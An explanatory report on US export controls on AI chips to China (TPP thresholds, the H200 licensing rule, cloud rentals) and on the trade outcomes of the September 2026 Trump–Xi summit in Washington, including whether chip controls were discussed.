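# US chip export controls and the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, September 2026

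## What could China buy under US chip controls when Xi arrived?

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September 2026 for a three-day visit, his first to the United States in nearly three years, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). He and Donald Trump held talks on 24 September. They discussed trade, artificial intelligence, Taiwan, the Korean Peninsula and the Middle East, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

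When Xi arrived, Chinese companies could legally buy some American AI chips, but only with a licence from the US government. The best chip they could buy was Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips were not for sale to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in data centres abroad.

### Why AI developers need advanced chips

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly makes a prediction from a piece of data, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. AI chips perform that operation many thousands of times in parallel, and developers link thousands of chips to train a single large model. A developer with slower chips can still train a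 model, but needs more chips, electricity and time.

A chip running a finished AI model repeatedly fetches the model's numbers from memory as it generates an answer. At that stage, memory speed usually matters more than calculation speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a technical profile of a Blackwell chip. The 2026 US rules therefore set one limit for arithmetic and another for memory.

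The United States justifies the controls on military grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. They also wrote that they did not want to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. These two aims conflict, and many of the changes to the controls since 2022 have shifted the balance between them.

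### How an export control works

An export control forbids selling certain goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS issue a final rule without first publishing a draft for comment. BIS has done so, explaining in 2023 that a six-month delay before the October 2022 controls took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up.

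The permission is called an export licence. An exporter first works out whether the product is on the control list, then looks at where it is going, who will use it and for what. If the rules call for a licence, the exporter applies, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The starting point for that decision makes a great deal of difference:

- Under a presumption of denial, officials begin from "no", and the applicant has to give them a reason to depart from it. In practice few companies bother to apply.
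- Under case-by-case review, officials begin from no fixed answer and weigh each sale on its facts. They can still refuse.
- Under a presumption of approval, officials begin from "yes". The 2023 rule gave this treatment to most advanced chips bound for countries outside the group under a US arms embargo, as long as the buyer had no parent company inside that group.

China is in the embargoed group. The controls cover direct exports from the United States to China, re-exports to China from third countries, and transfers from one owner to another within China.

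### Controls on chips, on machines and on companies

Washington restricts China's access to computing power in three separate ways, and news reports often run them together under the name "chip controls".

The chip controls apply to finished products. BIS sets a performance threshold, and selling a chip above it to any Chinese buyer requires a licence.

The controls on chipmaking equipment cover the machines that factories use to make advanced chips, and are meant to stop China from producing its own substitutes. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS issued them alongside the chip controls in October 2022 and widened them a year later, adding types of machine and extending the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under an arms embargo. Some critics think Washington should concentrate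 on these controls. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, a commentary from December 2025, argues that a handful of firms in allied countries make the machines, which are too large to smuggle, whereas chips are smuggled through shell companies and designers keep finding ways around each new threshold. This is a good argument for the long run, but it applies less to the next year or two, because developers need chips to train models now, and a machine takes years to produce a supply of them.

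The US restricts sales to named companies through blacklists, the best known of which is the Entity List. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed company goods that unlisted companies can buy without one. In September 2025 BIS extended this requirement to subsidiaries through the Affiliates Rule, which covers any company at least half owned by listed firms. The ownership can be direct or indirect, and the shares of several listed owners count together, as the law firm Wiley explains in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*. So if one listed firm held 30% of a company and another held 25%, the rule would cover that company. The Affiliates Rule was not in force when Xi arrived, because Washington had suspended it under the trade truce.

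### How the rules measure a chip

BIS ranks AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the 2023 rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. TPP is therefore the operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, the size of the numbers processed. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

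How the controls treat the H200 depends on which measure of speed BIS uses. Nvidia's headline speeds assume that its chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation, a technique called sparsity. BIS uses the "dense" speed, without the skipping, which is half the headline figure.

Nvidia's H200 datasheet (2023) lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which a footnote marks as "with sparsity". The dense speed is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits, the speed is 1,979 trillion with sparsity and 989.5 trillion without, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives the same TPP. Using the 8-bit figure with sparsity by mistake would give 31,664 and wrongly put the H200 above the limit that BIS set in 2026.

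For the B200, a Blackwell chip, SemiAnalysis gives dense speeds of 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. Either speed gives a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia lists two 4-bit speeds for the DGX B200, a machine containing eight of these chips. The lower is 72,000 trillion, or 9,000 trillion per chip, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure.

Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker chip, for the Chinese market. Its usually quoted speed is 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

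| Chip | Dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Position under the performance thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Just under the thresholds of 2023 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Over the 2023 threshold of 4,800, under the 2026 ceiling of 21,000 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Over both |

The 2023 rule has a second measure as well, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it a buyer could get round the TPP threshold with a larger number of small, efficient chips. A chip for data centres needs a licence for China in any of these cases:

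- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a licence if its silicon covers 500 square millimetres, because its density is then 4, above the limit of 3.2. If the silicon covers 700 square millimetres, the density falls to about 2.9 and the chip does not need one. The H20's density is also under 3.2, because its silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres, and its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400. The controls are looser for gaming chips. They do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

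### From the first controls to the H200

BIS announced the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. A year later, it replaced the original chip thresholds with the TPP and density tests, which took effect on 17 November 2023. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. Applications to sell China anything above the thresholds faced a presumption of denial.

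Nvidia designed the H20 to meet those thresholds, and for a while this worked. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale anyway. Three months later it allowed sales again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, on the condition that 15% of the revenue go to the US government, according to Just Security's commentary. Meeting the published thresholds therefore does not guarantee that a chip will stay on sale.

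On 29 October 2025, the day before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, Trump said he would talk to Xi about the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China that would have outperformed the H20. White House officials and members of Congress objected, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025), and the Busan deal did not include the chip.

Less than six weeks later, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a different chip, the H200, to China, and that its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Just Security's commentary treats this as a delayed result of the Busan meeting, where it argues Xi had made chip restrictions a subject of negotiation. The timing is consistent with that view, but the American summary of the Busan deal lists no such promise, and officials gave a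 commercial reason for the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a statement from the bureau that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### The conditions on an H200 sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 still required a license, but BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the seller met a long list of conditions. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

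The first condition is that the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800, while the B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and about 8,000. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips under the limits, and the wide margin above the H200 suggests that it also chose the limits to include the MI325X.

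The rule also limits volume. The total computing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the model's first US delivery to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, all Chinese buyers together could receive 300,000. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its allowance is zero. BIS also applied the rule only to chips already on the US market when it published the text. A slower Blackwell designed for China, as the B30A would have been, could therefore not have qualified even with a TPP under 21,000.

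The seller must also certify that exports to China will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

Every shipment must also pass through an independent laboratory, which checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states and may do so by testing a sample from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the sale. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip cannot go straight from an Asian factory to a Chinese customer on these terms. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that re-exports and shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial.

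That detour through the United States probably explains how the government collects its money. The conditions in the BIS rule don't include a payment, but Washington raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan enters the United States as an import before it leaves for China, and the tariff is due when it arrives. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on imports is a legally safer way to collect what Trump had described as a fee on sales to China.

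The remaining conditions concern the customer. The chips may not go to a military or intelligence user, to a blacklisted company, or into work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own clients. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips over the internet, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

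It is hard to judge how well this would work. A laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves, but once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, BIS depends largely on reports from the seller and the customer. BIS did reserve the right to check the certifications by any method it chooses.

Few H200s had reached China by September 2026. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that only limited deliveries had followed by late August, largely because Beijing was itself holding back purchases.

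### What China could not buy, and what it could rent

The B200 and every other chip above the 2026 ceiling remained under a presumption of denial. The controls on chipmaking equipment and the blacklists also remained in place.

Chinese companies could not avoid the controls by building data centres abroad. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they need a licence to supply controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for a data centre in another country. Some exporters may have thought otherwise, because the bureau had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce parts of the broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The requirement for Chinese-owned companies is older than that rule and had never lapsed, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. On paper, this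 meant that a Chinese company got case-by-case review if it wanted H200s for a site in China, but faced a presumption of denial if it wanted them for its own site in, say, Malaysia.

When Xi came to Washington, Chinese developers could rent more powerful American chips than they could buy. An export control applies when a chip moves from one country or owner to another. If a company with no Chinese parent buys Blackwell chips for a data centre outside China and sells computing time over the internet, a Chinese developer can train a model on those chips without moving them. In the same guidance of May 2026, BIS told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the export rules that they did not have to stop their operations, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* also reports. Chinese firms had been renting from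 cloud providers since at least 2025, according to Just Security's commentary. The customer checks in the H200 rule did not cover these rentals, since they apply to chips that a seller exports to China under licence.

### The trade truce

A separate agreement covered tariffs and several other restrictions. Trump and Xi reached it in Busan after a dispute that autumn over US blacklists and Chinese controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives its terms.

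The United States halved a 20% tariff imposed over the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. It kept a second, general tariff on Chinese goods at 10% until 10 November 2026, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025). It also dropped a planned additional 100% tariff, according to Fortune (2025), and suspended its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspends the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026.

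China promised to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, end its retaliation against American chip companies, suspend some tariffs on US farm products and buy large amounts of soybeans through 2028. The White House wrote that China would also "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but Fortune described only a one-year suspension of the stricter controls that Beijing had announced in October 2025. Fortune's account is more believable, since EY was advising companies at the time to prepare for new Chinese licensing requirements.

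Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 changed little of this. China added a commitment to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year until 2028, and the two sides agreed in principle to lower tariffs on some non-sensitive goods (Terzer, *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business*, 2026). At the time, neither government would confirm that the truce would continue past its end date (NPR, *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

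The Affiliates Rule was the only US export control in the truce, which never covered the performance thresholds for chips. If the truce had lapsed, that rule would have come back into force. The H200 would have stayed on sale to China under licence and Blackwell would have stayed unavailable, because the BIS rules governing both chips have no end date.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, less than seven weeks after Xi's arrival. On the day Xi landed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and then announced that the two governments would extend it to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

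## What did Trump and Xi agree on trade and investment?

The two governments extended the trade truce by two months and drew up lists of goods for lower tariffs, worth about $30 billion on each side. They also further defined two joint bodies they had announced in May, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Washington also announced that China would buy American coal. Officials had prepared nearly all of this before the leaders met. By 20 November, China had put the truce extension into effect, but the tariff cuts were still unfinished.

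### The visit day by day

The trade deal began in Beijing, where Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May 2026. They agreed to create both boards, and their governments agreed in principle to cut tariffs on equal amounts of trade, according to Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Over the summer, the two governments asked companies for their views on the cuts, Wu reported in *On tariffs, China and US ask industry a US$30 billion question* (2026).

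Bessent and He Lifeng lead the negotiations. Their teams held an eighth round of talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a Commerce Ministry statement. Bessent announced the truce extension on Fox News on the last day of the talks. That evening Trump met Xi on the tarmac at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington. Trump was the first US president to welcome a foreign leader there since Barack Obama met Pope Francis in 2015, according to Reuters' *Trump-Xi summit begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026).

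Trump and Xi gave speeches at the White House on 24 September and then held talks. Trump said the two countries had made progress on trade since May. Xi said American companies were welcome in China and that he hoped the United States would treat Chinese companies fairly. The Korea Times reported that Xi afterwards described a new trade arrangement as good news for industries in both countries, while Trump spoke of a more balanced trade relationship.

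On 25 September, his last day, Xi had tea at the White House and visited the National Archives (Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom, *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that day that talks on a broader trade agreement would continue (Law360, *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*).

### What each government announced

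A US official promised details of the trade deals for Monday, 28 September, according to AAP's *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and US archives tour* (2026), but the two governments released them over four days. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Beijing published a list of eight results on 26 September. The White House released the lists of goods on 27 September, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry gave its account on 28 September.

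The American and Chinese accounts cover the same subjects but differ on how firm the commitments are. The American column below draws on White House announcements, as reported in AFP's *White House releases list of products US, China could tax less* (2026) and quoted in Human Events' *Trump, Xi reach $30 BILLION tariff reduction deal after summit* (2026), and on statements by Bessent and Greer. The Chinese column draws on Xinhua and on Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026).

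| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Extended to 10 January 2027 | Extended to 10 January 2027; both sides to seek a further extension before the end of 2026 | Agreed; China put its part into effect in November |
| Tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | "Recommendations" for better treatment, with no rates or dates | Agreed cuts, with about 90% of products falling to ordinary rates | Lists agreed; cuts unfinished on 20 November |
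| Coal | China to import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and 2028 | Lower tariffs to make imports easier; no tonnage | Tonnage announced by Washington only |
| Board of Trade | Created in May; has now approved its first lists | Agreed in the September talks; details to follow | Agreed |
| Board of Investment | Announced in May | Agreed in the September talks, for regular dialogue | Agreed |
| Working group on farm trade | Launched | Agreed; first meeting before the end of 2026 | Agreed |
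| Farm goods other than soybeans | At least $17 billion a year, promised in May; purchases behind schedule | No figure | Amount announced by Washington only |
| Broader trade deal | Under discussion | Talks to continue | Postponed |

The Chinese ministry listed two more economic results, which neither AFP nor Human Events mentions in its summary of the American announcements. China will process applications from foreign financial firms, including American ones, to do business and open branches in the country. The two sides will also keep talking about adding direct passenger flights. The ministry gave no number or deadline for either item.

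### The truce extension

Chinese officials call the truce the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, after the city where negotiators discussed it, while American accounts usually name it after Busan. The September extension added 61 days to its original one-year term.

Bessent had said in May that he was in no hurry to extend it. In September he said the extra two months would give both sides "more time to see what we can do on the economic front", and he told Fox News that he had explored a bigger deal with He instead of "a series of smaller things". The Chinese ministry said a short extension let both governments assess how well they had carried out the existing terms. It may also have suited Washington because China was behind on some of its purchases, and a new deadline gave American officials an early chance to raise the matter again.

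China put its part into effect on 9 November, a day before the old deadline, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Until 10 January 2027 Beijing will:

- keep a 24% additional tariff on American goods suspended, while still charging 10%;
- continue its export-control waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies;
- leave measures suspended against 11 American firms on its "unreliable entities" blacklist and 16 on its export-control list;
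- charge no special port fees on ships linked to the United States.

For its part, Washington needed to prolong its suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

The American tariffs are the weak point of the arrangement. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including those the truce had lowered. In March 2026 the administration opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices, and planned to use them to restore the old rates. Bessent said in May that he believed China would accept this "as long as they don't go higher", according to Huld. When China extended its side of the truce in November, its tariff commission noted the American plan and said it would adjust its countermeasures if necessary. A Section 301 tariff above the old level could therefore break the truce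 before January. One of the investigations, into excess industrial capacity, covers China and 15 other trading partners and could lead to additional tariffs, according to the Associated Press story *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (2026), published by ABC News.

### The $30 billion lists

The White House called the listed products "non-sensitive goods". The American list has 77 entries for imports from China, among them plastic tableware, bed linen, umbrellas, kitchen appliances, fireworks and Christmas ornaments. The Chinese list has 1,619 entries for imports from the United States, including beef, pork, grain, dairy products, whiskey, timber, coal and medical equipment.

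ABC News reported that the agreement excludes chips, electric vehicles and batteries. The American list excludes even simple electronics, such as toys with Ethernet, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or another radio link, according to IANS's *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (2026). Because negotiators had limited this part of the talks to non-sensitive goods, they had no reason to discuss advanced chips in it.

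The Chinese ministry described the deal as a firm agreement to cut tariffs. Tariffs on about 90% of the products on each side would fall to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary rates a country charges most trading partners. If the ordinary rate on a product were 5% and tariffs aimed only at China added 20 percentage points, the total would fall from 25% to 5%. Both governments would make the cuts at the same time, once each had completed its legal procedures.

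The American terms are much looser. The two governments will review the lists "with a view toward" lowering tariffs, according to AFP. IANS reported that the board had approved the lists, but that neither government had announced a reduction and the framework gave no rate or date. Greer spoke of goods that "could benefit from more favorable tariff treatment in the future". On 10 November AsiaOne still described the plan as "yet to be finalised". Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also referred to an unfinished tariff deal.

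The lists do not protect these goods from future tariff disputes. Each government still has to decide on the tariff reductions under its own law. Officials can also propose changes to the lists later, though both governments expect to change them no more than once a year.

If the cuts take effect, they will matter more to American exporters than to Chinese ones. US exports to China were about $68 billion in the first seven months of 2026, and Chinese exports to the United States were about $270 billion in the first eight, according to figures Prashant Bhayani of BNP Paribas Wealth Management gave the Associated Press. At that pace, full-year exports would be about $117 billion and $405 billion, so $30 billion would be roughly 26% of US exports to China but only 7% of Chinese exports to the United States. The comparison is approximate because officials valued the lists using 2024 trade figures.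 Greer put the American share at about 30%.

Lynn Song, an economist at the bank ING, thought removing the China-specific tariffs entirely would help the affected products more than a partial cut would. Gary Ng of Natixis, another bank, expected the American list to lower US inflation slightly and give Chinese manufacturers an outlet for surplus production.

### The Boards of Trade and Investment

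Greer dates the Board of Trade to Trump's May visit, but the Chinese ministry lists the agreement to establish it among the results of the September talks. Both descriptions are probably fair, because the leaders announced the board in May and officials worked out its mandate and structure later.

Bessent and Greer head the American side of the board and He Lifeng heads the Chinese side, according to IANS. Their deputies drew up the lists of goods and will monitor trade in them. They expect to meet at least once a quarter and may suggest more products.

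The board's initial focus is non-sensitive goods, so the two sides are unlikely to use it to negotiate chip controls. Greer said in May that they had not discussed those controls in Beijing.

The working group on farm trade is part of the board. The White House wrote that the board had "launched" the group, while the Chinese ministry said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, with the ministry and Greer's office leading it jointly. The White House wants the group to tackle barriers to market access. But the ministry expects it to discuss access in both directions, and China's own complaints include long-standing American restrictions on its seafood and dairy products.

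The Board of Investment has a smaller role, as a forum for officials to regularly discuss investment opportunities and barriers. This forum was the summit's main result on investment, since the Chinese account of the September talks includes no sum to be invested and no industry that either country would open to the other.

### Soybeans, other farm goods and coal

China made its two main promises to buy farm goods before the September summit. In the Busan deal, it agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, which it did, and 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028. In May, the White House announced the second promise, to buy $17 billion a year of other farm goods.

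On 23 September Bessent said that China was on track with the 25 million tonnes of soybeans but behind on the other farm goods, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* reported. Part of the problem may be that China had not publicly accepted the $17 billion target for those other goods. In May its Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two countries would expand farm trade but did not confirm that figure, according to Huld.

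The same number also appears in reports on the tariff lists. AsiaOne wrote that the tariff package includes roughly $17 billion of American farm goods, but that figure is the value of goods that China imported in 2024 and that might now get a lower tariff, not a promise to buy anything.

China moved faster on permits. The US Meat Export Federation confirmed that by late May China had renewed the expired registrations of 425 American beef facilities for five years and added 77 new ones. The White House announced in May that China had approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. The ministry's September statement contains no further aircraft order.

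Coal was the main new purchase at the September summit. The White House gave a figure of at least 10 million tonnes "in 2027 and 2028", which could mean 10 million in each year or over both. The Chinese ministry gave no quantity, but said that the two sides had included coal in the tariff cuts and that this should make imports easier in those two years. The tariff cuts were unfinished in November, so Chinese buyers were still waiting for the lower rate meant to encourage the purchases.

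American farm groups wanted a more durable agreement with better access to the Chinese market, according to JC Post's *U.S., China extend trade truce* (2026). The September deal extended the existing terms by two months and set up a working group.

### Assessments of the summit

Most press assessments were unenthusiastic. Rao (2026), in *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance*, described minor concessions on trade, and Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom saw personal diplomacy rather than economic breakthroughs. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) noted that the United States had secured an extension of the truce, "but only a short one".

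The official list of results supports this view. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts all the trade results into a single item, in which the two countries endorse what their negotiators had already agreed. In three other items, they establish a dialogue on AI, recall that they were allies in the Second World War, and welcome two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

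Stability was arguably itself the result. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% at one point in 2025. Compared with that, a year in which the leaders met repeatedly and kept the truce going is an achievement, even if each meeting produced little. Rao (2026) reported in *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions* that the extension had raised hopes of steady relations. The Chinese government makes the same argument more strongly. Its Commerce Ministry said the extension offered businesses a relatively stable and predictable environment, and the first of Xinhua's eight items is an agreement to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

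The claim of stability is stronger than the claim of predictability. The truce lasted past its original deadline, and the leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But a company placing orders in October for delivery in February could not know what tariff it would pay. The disputes over trade and AI chips also remained unresolved after Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

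Some analysts argue in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Trump gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026, while Xi improved his standing in the world. On trade alone, the September results look more even, because the tariff lists favour American exporters in proportion to their sales and both governments got the same two months.

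## Were chip export controls discussed at the summit?

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the trade negotiators did not bargain over licences for advanced chips. Neither government announced a change to the chip rules. It is not known whether Trump and Xi mentioned the subject in private.

A claim that the summit "left out" chip controls can mean several things, and the evidence is better for some of them than for others:

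- Easing the controls was probably not on the American agenda. The Commerce Secretary said three weeks earlier that he did not expect it.
- There is no proof that nobody raised the controls. Greer spoke only about the trade talks, and few details of the leaders' own conversation came out.
- The two sides almost certainly agreed no change to the chip rules.
- The chip rules stayed in force, which is beyond dispute.

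The trade deal did include one export control, the Affiliates Rule, whose suspension Washington prolonged in November.

### What officials said before the summit

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, gave the clearest indication before the summit. On 2 September, at a press conference after a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a questioner asked him whether Trump and Xi might consider easing technology export controls. He said "I don't think so", according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026).

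Lutnick thought further easing was unnecessary because China had not used the access it already had. He said Trump had offered to sell it the H200 and equivalent chips from AMD and others, but Beijing had expressed concerns and had not bought them. Trump had held out an olive branch, he said, and "we're just gonna let it go".

*미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의* (정, 2026), a South Korean news story based on CNBC's coverage of the remarks, summarised them as a forecast that easing the controls would not be a main item on the agenda. It also reported that Trump planned to discuss AI.

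Lutnick was right that H200 sales in China were weak. They brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). But he was answering a question about easing the controls, so his answer did not rule out a Chinese complaint about them. He could also speak only for Washington, and Xi could raise the controls himself.

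Lutnick does not seem to have been a hardliner on chips. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in November, in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, that according to their sources he had held up new limits on Nvidia's sales even though Trump had approved action three times. If so, he had little reason to play down the chance that controls would be eased, which makes his forecast more believable.

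The rest of the American agenda is harder to establish. On the eve of the talks, Trump's specific goals were still unclear, according to CBS News' *Trump rolls out the red carpet for Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026).

Senate Democrats worried that Trump would give up the controls. At a news conference on 23 September, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer urged him to "draw a hard line" and called him the first president to have negotiated away American export controls. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". In the statement Roll Call quoted, he did not promise to keep the controls out of the talks. Roll Call published this exchange the evening before the leaders met, so it does not show what Trump and Xi discussed.

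### Greer's account of the trade talks

Greer spoke to CNBC on 25 September, the day after the White House meeting. The fullest account is a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). Greer said the two countries were in "a managed trade situation" and had made progress in recent weeks of negotiation. He said the United States would send China farm products and medical devices in return for consumer goods and other "non-sensitive" items.

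Greer also said that the two governments had agreed to keep some of this trade out of future quarrels. If a new dispute or tariff came along, "we just leave those things to the side". In the full quotation, he was talking about ordinary goods that new tariffs would spare, not chips too sensitive to discuss. The summary that The Korea Times printed above the story could mislead readers, because it has the two sides leaving "certain sensitive items aside". Greer's account was also more optimistic than the official lists of goods justify, since they do not protect anything from future tariffs.

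Reuters paraphrased Greer as saying the talks did not cover a small amount of high-quality American chips that require licences. He said conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations". He called the chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they keep the United States ahead in the race for superintelligence, the administration's name for AI.

Greer's answer is the best available evidence that the negotiators did not discuss chips, because he was one of them. It is weaker evidence about the leaders, because "these negotiations" most naturally means the trade talks, which ended the day before Trump and Xi sat down together. "Not really" also leaves room for a passing mention. And Greer was talking about chips, so his answer does not cover chipmaking equipment or the blacklists.

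Greer and Lutnick gave different reasons for keeping chips out of the talks. Lutnick saw no point in offering China more when it wasn't buying the chips it was already allowed to have, which suggests he might have considered easing the controls if the H200 had sold well. Greer's reason, the wish to stay ahead in AI, would apply however many chips China wanted to buy. The two men may have had different products in mind, since Lutnick was discussing the H200 and Greer's phrase "crown jewels" better describes Blackwell. But the difference matters for future talks because Chinese demand could change quickly, while the American wish to stay ahead probably won't.

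### What the leaders and governments made public

The speeches at the White House on 24 September do not show whether export controls were discussed. Trump spoke of "common interests" and a "truly great friendship", according to Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026). Xi said he hoped Chinese companies would get fair treatment in the United States. He might have meant export controls, tariffs or limits on Chinese investment.

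Two days earlier, Trump had said more bluntly at the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot" and that "we're going to keep it that way". This is close to Greer's reason for not negotiating over chips.

Very little is known about the private conversation. *Trump-Xi meeting light on substance* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) reported that afternoon that few details had emerged.

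The written announcements came later. According to *US China trade deal* (2026), the White House fact sheet covered investment and critical minerals as well as the trade results. Neither this account of the fact sheet nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry's list of trade results includes a change to chip controls.

A government's summary of a meeting can leave out a subject that the leaders discussed. The White House's summary of the May meeting in Beijing mentioned fentanyl, farm purchases and Iran but not Taiwan, which was central to China's account, according to Fox News' *White House readout Trump Xi meeting omits Taiwan* (2026).

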